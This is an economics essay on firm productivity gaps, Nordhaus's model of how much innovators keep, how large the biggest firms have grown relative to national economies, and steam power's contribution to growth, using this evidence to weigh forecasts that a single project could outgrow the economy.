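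An advantage of this size rarely lets one factory take over its industry, because buyers don't treat competing products as identical. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, a factory's sales are proportional to its productivity raised to the power *s* − 1, where *s* measures how readily buyers switch between products. Estimates of *s* typically run from 3 to 10. At *s* = 3, a factory twice as productive as its rivals sells four times as much as each of them, and it would need to be ten times as productive to match the combined sales of a hundred rivals. At *s* = 10, where buyers switch much more readily, being 1.7 times as productive would be enough.

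### What the gap measures besides technology

Syverson calls total factor productivity a measure of ignorance. It includes the effects of better workers, software, management and brand names when the data on inputs leave them out. Most surveys also record a factory's revenue rather than the number of items it makes, so a factory that faces little local competition and charges more will look more efficient.

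Hsieh and Klenow attribute much of China's and India's productivity gap with the United States to how labour and capital are divided among firms. Suppose two firms have identical technology, but one has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank while the other pays high rates to informal lenders. The second firm will invest less and earn more on each unit of capital, so it will look more productive. In an undistorted market, they argue, efficient factories would expand and cut their prices until every factory earned the same revenue per unit of input. They calculated that allocating labour and capital as well as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Klenow (2022) equates this to roughly half of China's shortfall against the United States and a third of India's. He also reports that in American manufacturing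 much of the variation in value added per unit of capital is between factories of the same firm, which can presumably share their technology.

Some of the gap may come from errors in the data, which can look like distortions (Rotemberg and White 2017). When Hsieh and Klenow dropped the top and bottom 2% of factories instead of 1%, the estimated gain from a perfect allocation fell from 87% to 69% in China and from 128% to 106% in India. Errors among the remaining factories could account for more of the gap.

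### Frontier firms pull away

*The best versus the rest*, an OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compares firms with more than 20 employees in 24 countries. It defines the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry across all those countries, or about 80 companies in a typical industry. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker at frontier firms grew by 2.8% a year in manufacturing and 3.6% in services, compared with 0.6% and 0.4% at all other firms. The ratio of output per worker at frontier firms to that at other firms therefore rose by about 30% in manufacturing and by nearly half in services.

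Higher prices explain less than a third of the divergence in total factor productivity between frontier firms and others. The remainder could reflect technology, broadly defined to include software and know-how that company accounts don't list as capital. *The best versus the rest* (Criscuolo, Andrews and Gal, 2019) reports that the divergence was strongest in information and communication services, where frontier firms also gained market share and the top 2% pulled away from the rest of the top 5%.

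Frontier firms are three to four times as productive as the others. A manufacturer one third as productive as the frontier, with productivity growing 0.6% a year, would need about 180 years to reach the frontier's present level. We can infer little from that figure about any particular firm's lead, because firms that slip drop out of the top 5% and others take their place.

According to estimates in Syverson's survey, a factory typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage over the industry average from one year to the next. At that rate, a factory 40% above average would be 3% to 12% above it after five years. Errors in the data exaggerate this decline, since a factory that looks excellent because of a clerical mistake will look ordinary the next year. Klenow also lists the persistence of productivity gaps among his main facts.

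### How quickly rivals catch up

Companies usually can't keep new products and processes secret for long. In a survey that Edwin Mansfield published in 1985, 100 American firms reported that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, rivals had detailed information about how the finished product or process worked.

Rivals who know how a product works still need time and money to copy it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Within four years, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed senior research executives in more than a hundred manufacturing industries. For new products, the executives generally rated a head start,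 the experience gained from early production, and sales and service as better protection than patents. Levin and colleagues describe the answers as informed opinions rather than measurements.

Technology spreads far more slowly between countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) traced 15 technologies through 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with newer technologies arriving sooner. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries faster, but the share of people and firms who end up using them has diverged between rich and poor countries.

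Mansfield's one year is closer to the lead a project would have than Comin and Hobijn's 45 years. A project's lead lasts until the fastest capable follower catches up, and that follower is likely to be a well-funded company in the same field. The 45 years is an average delay across countries, which has more to do with roads, schooling and capital than with secrecy.

Some evidence suggests that catching up has become harder. Criscuolo and colleagues found that firms below the frontier were closing the gap more slowly than before, and that weak firms were less likely to leave the market. OECD's *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (2024) found that the productivity gap between firms kept widening until the COVID-19 pandemic. It also found that an industry's productivity tends to grow faster in the years after its best firms pull away from the middle,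 which suggests successful innovation, and more slowly after its worst firms fall behind, which suggests that technology is failing to spread.

The causes remain disputed. New methods may depend more on unwritten know-how and on costly complements such as software and retrained staff. Leading firms may also buy patents to block rivals. Regulation seems to matter too. The OECD economists estimated that the gap in services would have widened up to 50% less if governments had opened retail and professional services to competition as fast as telecommunications. However, *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism*, from ITIF, a think tank sympathetic to large firms, cites a study of 60,000 Spanish companies in which laggards invested more in new technology to catch up. The most recent figures, in the OECD's *Productivity patterns across industries*, are for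 countries instead of firms. Productivity growth now differs more between countries, especially in industries that use digital technology heavily, and uneven adoption is one possible reason.

### Nordhaus's model of what innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He called these profits Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who made innovation central to his theory of growth.

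The model starts with a competitive industry in which everyone produces at cost C0 and sells at that price. An innovator then lowers its own cost to C1 and charges

P1 = C1 + *a*(C0 − C1)

where *a* is the appropriability ratio. If the cost falls from 100 euros to 90 and *a* is 0.07, the price is 90.70 euros. The innovator makes 70 cents on each item and the buyer saves 9.30 euros.

Profits then erode as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes profits shrink at a constant rate λ, so the innovator's share of the saving falls from *a* to *a*e^(−λθ) after θ years. At λ = 0.2, the innovator has lost half of its original share after three and a half years, and 86% after ten.

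In an industry with continual innovation, the profit at any moment is the sum of what remains from every past advance. If costs fall at a steady rate *h*, the saving made θ years ago was *h*e^(*h*θ) times today's cost, and the innovators still keep *a*e^(−λθ) of it. Adding up all past years gives the steady margin of profit over cost:

margin = *a*·*h*/(λ − *h*)

With *a* = 0.07, λ = 0.2 and productivity growth *h* of 1.3% a year, the margin is about 0.5% of cost. Innovators' extra profits would be a very small part of the economy.

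Nordhaus estimated *a* from data on all American private business except farms for 1948–2001. If innovators keep a large share of the gain, profits should be higher when productivity grows faster, so he compared productivity growth with the profit margin, measured as the ratio of property income to total cost. He used single years and ten-year averages and several forms of the equation. When growth was one percentage point faster, the margin was 0.38 to 0.52 points higher. In the steady-state formula, when *h* is small, each extra point of growth raises the margin by about *a*/λ points, so *a* is roughly that increase times λ. He set λ at 20% a year, in line with patent renewals, and his eight estimates of *a* ranged from 5.9% to 10.4%. He took 7% as his central value.

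The share that an innovator keeps of all the gains, present and future, is smaller than *a*, because the buyers' saving continues after the profit has eroded. If sales grow at rate *g* and future money is discounted at rate *r*, that share is

share = *a*(*r* − *g*)/(λ + *r* − *g*)

Nordhaus used 3% for *g* and 10% for *r*, so *r* − *g* is 7%. He concluded that innovators kept 2.2% of the total surplus, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%. The formula gives 1.8% for *a* = 7% and 2.2% for *a* = 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates.

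Nordhaus applied the result to the technology shares of the late 1990s, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) describes. Suppose computing, software and telecommunications make up 5% of output and their productivity starts growing by 15% a year. If the firms kept 90% of the gains, their shares would be worth about $6 trillion more, close to the actual rise. If they kept 7%, the increase would be about $400 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he blamed the bubble on a mistake like that of an alchemist who learns to make gold cheaply and expects the old price to last.

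### The limit on profit from a very large advance

The innovator's profit on each item is *a*(C0 − C1), which cannot exceed *a* × C0 even if the new cost is zero. If buyers purchase the same number of items as before, total profit therefore cannot exceed *a* times what they used to spend. With *a* = 0.07, a method that cut the cost of an item from 100 euros to one would lead to a price of 7.93 euros and a profit of 6.93 euros, and eliminating the last euro of cost would raise that profit by seven cents.

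The profit per item stays below this limit, *a* × C0, even when costs fall as fast as profits erode and the steady-margin formula gives an infinite margin. The margin is the ratio of profit to cost, and it grows because the cost is shrinking toward zero.

The innovator can earn more than this limit when a lower price brings in more sales. Nordhaus derived his pricing rule for small innovations, which hardly change the quantity sold. Suppose buyers of the 100-euro item spend the same 100 euros on 12.6 items at the new price. The innovator's profit is then 87 euros, more than twelve times the limit. Buyers gain about 253 euros by the standard measure, the area under the demand curve between the old and new prices, so the innovator keeps about a quarter of the combined gain. If demand grew this strongly, a breakthrough of the size Yudkowsky has in mind could earn its owner several times the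 share that Nordhaus estimated for small improvements.

### What it would take to keep half

A project that starts small and keeps half of the gains it creates would end up with about as much of the new output as everyone else combined. The share formula shows which values of *a* and λ would allow this for a single innovation. The last column counts only the first five years and assumes steady sales and no discounting.

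| Yearly erosion of profits (λ) | Years until half the profit has gone | *a* needed to keep half of all future gains | *a* needed to keep half of the first five years' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35 | 64% | 53% |
| 5% | 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 7% | 10 | 100% | 59% |
| 20% | 3.5 | Impossible (at most 26%) | 79% |
| 50% | 1.4 | Impossible (at most 12%) | Impossible (at most 37%) |

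At Nordhaus's λ, even an innovator that initially captured the whole saving would keep only about a quarter of the total. To keep half permanently, it would need both a very high *a* and a lead of a decade or more.

The conditions are much easier to meet over a short race. At λ = 20%, an innovator needs an *a* of only 55% to keep half of the first year's gains. Most forecasts of a sudden takeover cover months or a few years, so the share of the gains the project captures at the start matters more than how fast that share erodes. An *a* near 100% means selling at just below the rivals' cost, which a firm can do while nobody else has its method. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool would do this. Its difficulty would be building enough capacity to serve other industries before its secret leaked.

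### How far to trust the estimate

Nordhaus could not estimate λ and *a* together, and researchers' estimates of how fast the value of research depreciates range from 10% to 25% a year. The choice of λ greatly changes *a* but has much less effect on the final share. The last column below shows the share calculated from the average of his eight estimates of *a* at each λ.

| Assumed λ | Estimates of *a* | Share of all gains kept |
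|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–5.2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 5.9–10.4% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 9.9–15.7% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 13.7–20.9% | 2.6% |

If λ is higher, the observed profits must have started from a larger *a*, and the two effects nearly cancel. The assumed λ of 20% is also reasonable. If a successful imitation ended the innovator's profit, Mansfield's figure of 60% imitated within four years would imply a λ of about 23%. Syverson's figures for how quickly a factory's advantage fades imply 22% to 51%.

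The slope is less reliable than λ. Nordhaus's formula treats each change in productivity growth as permanent. If a year of fast growth is only temporary, the margin has no time to build up, and the slope measures *a* instead of *a*/λ. Then *a* would be about 39% and innovators would keep about 10% of the gains. Nordhaus tried an equation that allows for changing growth, but it gave negative erosion rates, apparently because profits and measured productivity rise and fall together over the business cycle. This also pushes the slope up, so it works in the opposite direction from the error caused by temporary growth. Foreign technology complicates the estimate further because it raises American productivity without raising American profits, and American firms also earn money abroad from their inventions.

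Nordhaus's definition of profit excludes the revenue that repays research costs. Suppose companies spend 1.5% of output on research and just recover it. One year's productivity growth of 1.3% has a present value of about 19% of output (1.3/0.07), so adding the recovered costs to both the innovators' gains and the total gains raises the innovators' share from 2.2% to about 9%. The 2.2% share is the better guide to how fast a project could grow by reinvesting its profits, and the 9% share to how much research its sales could pay for.

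Studies of individual innovations find that innovators keep a much larger share of the gain than Nordhaus estimated. Mansfield and colleagues estimated in 1977 that 17 innovations had a median return of 56% a year to society and 25% to the innovator. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used data on many American firms in 2013 and estimated returns of 55% and 21%. If both returns were steady streams of income, innovators would keep roughly 40% of the gain. These returns include the recovery of research costs, but that explains only part of the difference from Nordhaus's estimate. Nordhaus also measures innovators' share of the gains from all productivity growth, including better weather forecasts, ideas from universities and many improvements that no firm could sell, whereas Mansfield measures their share of the benefits of individual, deliberate innovations, which is closer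 to the position of a project with a breakthrough.

Industries also differ widely in how much of the gain they keep. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to capture a substantial part of the value of new medicines while their patents last and sometimes afterwards. Farming has had very rapid productivity growth, yet neither farmers nor the makers of their equipment have become unusually profitable. A national average of 2.2% could include some firms that keep half of the value they create, provided that most keep almost nothing.

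### Markups and superstar firms

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and several economists think large firms have since kept more of the gain from innovation. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup (the excess of price over the cost of producing one more item) at listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. David Autor and colleagues argue that sales have shifted towards "superstar" firms, which are highly productive and pay out a small share of their income in wages. The OECD's 2024 review found that value added had also moved towards such firms.

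Markups can rise without profits rising. A software company may spend a billion euros writing a program and almost nothing on each copy, so its markup is enormous even if it only breaks even. ITIF emphasises how hard such costs are to measure, and adds that small firms tend to have higher markups than large ones. By its count, the four largest firms in the average American industry held 34.3% of sales in 2002 and 35.3% in 2017. Studies that found a larger rise used broader categories, which group together industries that don't compete, such as couch sellers and blender sellers. Domestic corporate profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 1990 to 7.2% in 2019, and the rise was smaller when finance is excluded.

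These disagreements change the estimates from Nordhaus's formulas. If the whole 1.4-point rise in corporate profits were innovators' profit, the margin would be about 1.9% instead of 0.5%. At λ = 20% and unchanged productivity growth, *a* would then be about 27%, and innovators would keep 7% of the gains.

Gauti Eggertsson and colleagues estimated a much larger change, with profits above the cost of capital rising from about 3% to 17% of income between 1985 and 2015. ITIF doubts the figure because it depends on an uncertain estimate of that cost. If all of the increase came from innovation and λ were 20%, *a* would have to exceed 100%. So either much of the increase has another source, such as protection from competitors, or profits now erode far more slowly. If λ were 5%, *a* would be about 40% and innovators would keep about 24% of the gains. All innovating firms would share that 24%, so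 a firm that produced half of all the gains would collect about 12% of the total.

Part of a leader's profit can also come at its rivals' expense, as Kogan and colleagues found for patents. That part adds nothing to total surplus, but it widens the gap between the leader and the firms best placed to catch up.

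## How large a share of an economy one firm has held

If a big enough advantage could let one firm outgrow the rest of the economy, the largest firms in history should have come at least partway to doing so. On a like-for-like comparison, these firms were much smaller relative to national economies than popular rankings suggest. Such rankings show some companies as bigger than Japan and value a seventeenth-century trading company at trillions of dollars, but they usually compare a firm's sales or stock market value with a country's output.

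### Sales, market value and value added

A firm's value added is the figure to compare with GDP. *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002), a ranking by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, estimates it by adding a firm's pay and benefits, depreciation and pre-tax profit. ExxonMobil had the highest value added of the 200 multinationals covered, at $63 billion in 2000, or about 0.6% of American GDP and 0.2% of the world's.

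General Motors had value added of $56 billion that year, according to IndustriALL, a federation of trade unions. Its sales were about $185 billion, so a ranking by sales makes it look more than three times as large. The distortion is worse for retailers such as Walmart, which spends roughly three quarters of its revenue on the goods it resells.

Measured by value added, the hundred largest multinationals together produced 4.3% of world output in 2000, up from 3.5% in 1990, although the top fifty's share fell slightly. *Are Multinationals Really Bigger Than Nations?*, which uses the same measure, found that multinationals were "surprisingly small" compared with many countries, with no sign that they had been growing relative to those countries.

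Sales are the right measure of a firm's size for working out how much the whole economy gains when that firm becomes more productive. A firm that improves by 1% gets 1% more out of its bought-in materials as well as its own labour and machines, so the economy's output rises by 1% of the firm's sales. Gabaix therefore uses sales. In 1969 General Motors had sales equal to 2.47% of American GDP. A ten-week strike the next year cut its sales per worker by about 20%, after allowing for changes in the rest of its industry, and this directly reduced GDP by roughly 0.5%. Gabaix estimates the full effect at three times that, or about half of the year's shortfall in growth.

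Market value measures output less directly than sales do. *These Fortune 500 companies are bigger than most national economies* (Gioino, 2026) put Nvidia's market value at $4.24 trillion, ahead of Japan's GDP of $4.03 trillion, while noting that the two figures measure different things. Market value is what investors will pay for a claim on all of a company's future profits, whereas GDP is one year's production. If investors pay 25 times annual profit, a company worth $4.24 trillion earns about $170 billion a year, or 0.5% of American GDP.

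The Dutch East India Company is often called the most valuable company ever because of the same confusion, along with a problem in converting currency. Popular articles start from a market value of 78 million guilders at the company's height in 1637 and convert it to $7.9 trillion in modern money, or about $100,000 per guilder. At that rate, a Dutch labourer's yearly wage of around 300 guilders would be $30 million. If 300 guilders instead equals a modern wage of $40,000, the company was worth about $10 billion.

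The company's yearly business is a better guide to its share of output than either sum. In the first half of the eighteenth century, its auctions of Asian goods brought in very roughly 20 million guilders a year. Dutch national income was a few hundred million, so the company's sales were probably less than a tenth of it. Its value added was smaller still, because much of the money went to suppliers in Asia.

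### What a power law predicts for the largest firm

Most firms are tiny and a few are enormous. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used census data on 5.5 million American firms in 1997 and found that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index α close to 1, the value that defines Zipf's law. He estimated α at 1.008 with size measured by employees and 1.039 with size measured by receipts, and Gabaix cites a later figure of 1.059.

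*Large Firm Dynamics and the Business Cycle* (Carvalho and Grassi, 2017) shows that random growth, with weak firms closing and new ones opening, can produce this pattern even if no firm has a special advantage.

Under Zipf's law the second-largest firm is typically half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. The total for *n* firms is then the size of the largest multiplied by

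1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

For six million firms this comes to 16.2, so the largest firm would have 1/16.2, or about 6%, of all sales. American firms' total sales are about twice GDP, because they count the same materials several times, so the largest firm's sales would be about 12% of GDP. With α at 1.059, the same method gives 4% of all sales and 8% of GDP. No American firm's sales have come close to 8% of GDP.

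Axtell's counts show where the law breaks down. Each size class starts at three times the threshold of the one before, so if α equals 1, the number of firms above each threshold should fall to a third at every step. The table starts from the 842 firms that had at least 9,842 employees.

| Employees | Firms expected if α = 1 | Actual firms, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,842 or more | 842 | 842 |
| 29,525 or more | 281 | 232 |
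| 88,574 or more | 94 | 54 |
| 265,721 or more | 31 | 6 |
| 797,162 or more | 10 | 0 |

If the law held up to the single largest firm, that firm would have had about 8.3 million workers (842 × 9,842). The largest employer actually had fewer than 800,000. This gap barely affects Axtell's straight-line fit, because the largest firms are only a few points on a plot that covers millions of firms.

Gabaix's data on sales support the same conclusion. He squares each firm's ratio of sales to GDP, sums the squares and takes the square root. No firm's ratio can exceed this score, and if one firm did nearly all of a country's business, its ratio would be close to the score. The median score was 12% in his simulations of a million firms with α equal to 1. The score for the United States was 5.3% in 2008. The average across all countries was 22%, so firms in smaller economies could be much larger relative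 to GDP.

*Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from confidential census records of American firms. A lognormal distribution fit firm sizes better than a Pareto, and a combination of a lognormal and a Pareto with α different from 1 fit better still. An earlier version, *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2018), found that the best-fitting single Pareto had an α well below 1. That curve would predict an even bigger largest firm than a Pareto with α = 1, so it is an even worse guide to the sizes of the largest firms.

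Something therefore holds back the very largest firms. Antitrust law, the difficulty of managing a huge organisation and the limited size of any one market could all contribute, but the size data alone are not enough to separate their effects.

### The largest American firms since 1955

In 1955, at the peak of the car boom, General Motors had the highest share of any company in the table below. The figures for General Motors and for Walmart in 2001 come from Gabaix, the 2014 figure for Walmart from Carvalho and Grassi, and those for AT&T and Apple from *Some Facts about Dominant Firms* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2020).

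| Company | Year | Sales as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 1955 | 3.0% |
| General Motors | 1969 | 2.5% |
| General Motors | 1970, with the strike | 1.8% |
| AT&T | 1987 | 1.05% |
| Walmart | 2001 | 2.2% |
| Walmart, US sales only | 2014 | 1.9% |
| Apple | 2017 | 1.2%, of which 0.5% domestic |
| Amazon | 2025 | 2.3% |
| Walmart | Year to January 2026 | 2.3% |

The last two rows are recent. Estrada (2026) reported worldwide sales of $716.9 billion for Amazon and $713.2 billion for Walmart, which put Amazon ahead for the first time. The Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026) gives American GDP as $31.49 trillion a year at the end of 2025. Only General Motors, ExxonMobil, Walmart and Amazon have topped the Fortune 500 ranking of American firms by revenue in its 72 years, according to GeekWire's *Amazon knocks Walmart from the top spot on Fortune 500*. Companies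 have often held first place for many years. The leader's sales have mostly been between about 2% and 3% of GDP, though Exxon, ExxonMobil's predecessor, reached about 3.6% in 1980, when oil prices were very high.

Comparing worldwide sales with one country's GDP also makes firms that have expanded abroad look like a larger part of that economy than they are. Gutiérrez and Philippon compared domestic sales with domestic GDP and found that the share of the top American firms had been roughly flat for 40 years. They also found that the worldwide sales of the world's top firms had fallen slightly relative to world GDP since 2000.

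All of these shares are smaller when measured by value added. If a quarter of Walmart's sales remains after it pays for its goods, its value added is at most 0.6% of American GDP, even including its foreign shops. General Motors made many of its own parts in 1955, and if half its sales were value added, it produced 1.5% of American output.

Amazon's share has grown fastest. Its sales were about $3 billion in 2001, or 0.03% of GDP, and that ratio has risen nearly eightyfold in 24 years. Sales growth had slowed to 12% by 2025, when GDP grew about 5.6% before adjusting for inflation. At those rates, Amazon's sales would take about 50 more years to equal half of American GDP, and its value added would still be far lower.

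### Why the top 1% of firms is not one firm

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics to track the largest American corporations over a century. The top 1% by assets held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The top 1%'s share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Concentration rose earlier in manufacturing and mining, and after the 1970s in services and shops.

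*Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found the same in ten other advanced economies, where the top 1% of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) puts the top 1%'s share of sales at about 87% in Switzerland and 73% in Germany by 2020.

But the top 1% of American corporations is a lot of companies, about 4,600 in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010. With 80% of sales split among 58,000 firms, the average one has 0.0014%. According to Ma and colleagues, the top 1,000 American companies take about half of all company revenue, or an average of 0.05% each.

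A comparison with Zipf's law shows how differently the top group and the top firm can behave.

| Group | Share of sales under Zipf's law, six million firms | Approximate actual share, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, or 60,000 firms | 72% | 80% |
| Top 1,000 firms | 46% | 50% |
| Largest firm | 6% | 1% |

The American economy has slightly more large firms than the law predicts, but no firm as large as the largest it predicts. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of small groups, such as the top 20 firms, tend to find smaller increases in concentration than they do. Rising concentration is therefore good evidence that large organisations have gained on small ones, but little evidence about whether one of them could far outgrow the others.

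While sales have become more concentrated, the top 1% of firms by number of workers have employed about half of all workers throughout. In retail and wholesale trade, however, their share of workers has risen almost as fast as their share of sales. Ma and colleagues suggest that large manufacturers have expanded by automating. Automation matters to whether one project could dominate an economy, because the need to hire and train people is one of the limits on how fast a firm can grow. So far, the firms that relied less on hiring have still grown as a group.

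### Large firms in small economies

In 2003 the phone maker Nokia had worldwide sales of $37 billion, equal to 26% of Finland's GDP. Gabaix points out that this ratio is not a proper measure of Nokia's importance, since the company made and sold most of its phones abroad. Finnish economists put its value added in Finland at about 4% of GDP in 2000, its best year. According to an OECD analysis that Gabaix cites, Nokia still contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth that year.

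The other estimates of value added in the table come from applying UNCTAD's formula to company accounts. They are rough, and more likely too high than too low because they include work done abroad.

| Company | Worldwide sales as a share of home GDP | Value added as a share of home GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia (Finland) | 26% in 2003 | About 4% at its peak in 2000 |
| Samsung Electronics (South Korea), 2022 | 13% | About 5% |
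| Novo Nordisk (Denmark), 2023 | 8% | About 6% |
| TSMC (Taiwan), 2024 | 11% | About 9% |
| Saudi Aramco (Saudi Arabia), 2022 | About half | Over a quarter |

Nokia's position rested largely on engineering, along with design and efficient supply. It sold close to 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2008. Apple had introduced the iPhone in 2007, and phones running Google's Android software soon followed. Nokia agreed in 2013 to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Finland's output in 2014 was still below its 2008 level, partly because of Nokia's decline and partly because of the financial crisis and falling demand for paper. After ten years of leadership in a fast-growing technology, Nokia had accounted for about 4% of Finland's small economy, and it lost most of that share in about five years.

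Samsung's rise owed more to the state. From the 1960s, South Korean governments steered cheap credit to favoured family-owned groups. Samsung entered the memory-chip business in the 1980s with designs licensed from Micron, an American company, and then became very good at making the chips. Gabaix cites a study in which the combined sales of Samsung and Hyundai equalled 22% of South Korean GDP, though sales include the value of what the groups bought from others as well as the value they added.

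Novo Nordisk is the closest example of a firm that grew on a single invention. Its main product, semaglutide, treats diabetes and obesity, and in 2023 the company's market value passed Denmark's GDP. Early official figures suggested that Denmark's economy would hardly have grown that year without the drug industry. American regulators had approved semaglutide for weight loss in June 2021. Novo Nordisk's patents protected the molecule but could not stop Eli Lilly from developing a rival that produced greater weight loss, which the regulators approved in November 2023. By the end of 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost more than half of its peak market value and had announced 9,000 job cuts.

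TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, probably accounts for a larger share of its economy than any other modern firm that relies mainly on technology. Its value added is close to its sales because it buys relatively little from other firms and earns very high profits. The Taiwanese government helped found it in 1987 and supplied almost half of the money. Its lead rests on decades of small improvements in manufacturing, and has lasted although rivals can buy many of the same machines. TSMC is the best case for Yudkowsky's view that one organisation can build a long lead from modest steps, provided it keeps them.

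Saudi Aramco is far larger than any of them relative to its home economy because it holds the rights to most of Saudi Arabia's oil. Its profit before tax in 2022 was about $300 billion.

These shares are high mainly because the firms have small home economies and sell worldwide. TSMC's value added in 2024 was less than 0.1% of world output, and Aramco's in its record year was about 0.3%. A project that outgrew the world economy would need a share more than a hundred times as large as Aramco's.

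### Companies with a monopoly

In 1602 the Dutch parliament forced several competing trading ventures to merge into the Dutch East India Company and gave it the sole right to Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The company could also build forts, sign treaties and wage war. In 1621 its troops killed or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to control the supply of nutmeg. Its chief innovation was a permanent fund of capital whose shares investors could trade. Other companies could copy this arrangement. Competition, debt and a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 ruined the company. The Dutch state took it over in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

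The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, won control of Bengal with its own army in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833, but by the 1850s the company governed most of India and raised around £30 million a year there, roughly half as much as the British government usually raised at home. The Crown took over its territory in 1858, after a large uprising.

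No other company in this section came as close to dominance in the strongest sense, the power to overrule others. Little of that power came from inventions the company owned, and tax revenue sustained it. The company's history supports the idea that a private organisation can turn a local military advantage into control of a much larger economy, but it is not evidence that a firm can become dominant by selling better products until it outgrows everyone else.

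Standard Oil grew by becoming more efficient and by aggressively buying competitors. John D. Rockefeller's firm had about a tenth of American oil refining in 1870 and about 90% ten years later. It bought most of its competitors in Cleveland within a few months in 1872, and it used its size to win secret discounts from railways. It also cut waste, and its chemists found a way to remove sulphur from Ohio's foul-smelling crude oil. Most of its growth came from mergers, since slightly better refining could not have raised its share that much in a decade.

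Even at that point, Standard Oil's share of the economy was small. Its profit of about $83 million in 1906 was roughly 0.3% of American output, and its value added, which also includes wages and depreciation, was well under 1%. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere let competitors in, and its share of refining had fallen to about two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up into 34 companies. In 1913 one of those companies began using William Burton's cracking process, which started the long fall in refining costs that Enos measured.

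The Bell telephone company had the strongest claim to a monopoly based on invention. Alexander Graham Bell's patents of 1876 and 1877 let it shut out other telephone makers in the United States until the patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Its main challenger, the telegraph company Western Union, left the telephone business in 1879 in return for a fifth of Bell's rental income from telephones. After the patents expired, thousands of independent companies entered, and by 1907 they had about as many telephones as Bell.

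Bell, renamed AT&T, won back its position by buying independent companies and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. From 1913 it accepted government oversight in exchange for being left largely intact. In 1983, the year before an antitrust settlement broke it up, it employed about a million people. Its revenue was a little under 2% of American GDP, and its value added was perhaps 1.5%, about the same share as General Motors' in 1955.

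AT&T also had perhaps the best single source of new technology in the twentieth century. Its research arm, Bell Labs, pioneered transistors, lasers and computer operating systems, as the American Economic Association notes. But much of the gain went to others. AT&T licensed the transistor to other manufacturers for a modest fee from 1952, and a 1956 antitrust settlement made it license its existing patents for free and kept it out of most businesses other than telephones. AT&T could not use its inventions to enter the rest of the economy, partly because of that settlement.

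## What the largest technologies and the leading nations gained

AT&T's size is a poor measure of the transistor's value because much of the gain went to others. But an advance that raised national output by half would make its owner enormously rich even if the owner kept only a small part of the gain. Economic historians mainly use two methods, growth accounting and social saving, to estimate how much a single technology added to the economy.

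### What steam added to British growth

Growth accounting divides output growth among its sources. Each input contributes its growth rate multiplied by its share of national income, and the remainder is growth in total factor productivity. Suppose workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital 40%. If the number of workers grows by 1% a year, capital by 2% and output by 2.4%, then labour contributes 0.6 percentage points, capital 0.8 and productivity the remaining 1.0.

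*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied this method to steam power in Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and income from steam engines was about 1.2% of national income. The additional engines therefore added 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker (5.2 × 0.012). The falling cost of steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26. The total of 0.38 points was the highest for any period between 1760 and 1910 and roughly a third of all growth in output per worker at the time.

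Steam had contributed almost nothing to growth for decades after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. It added 0.01 points a year before 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, when water still supplied as much power as steam. Steam spread slowly because it was expensive. For the same work, earlier engines burned about 30 pounds of coal and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Watt's engine therefore reduced coal use by a factor of 2.4 and later improvements reduced it by a further factor of 6, a pattern much like the one Enos found in oil refining. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on growth at about 80 years.

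The yearly figures add up to 21 points over 150 years, so steam engines and railways raised British output per worker by about 23%. If one firm had owned all of them and kept the whole gain, it would have ended with roughly a fifth of British output. This estimate leaves out steamships and the savings that factories made by clustering together, which may have been considerable after 1850.

### Doing without railways

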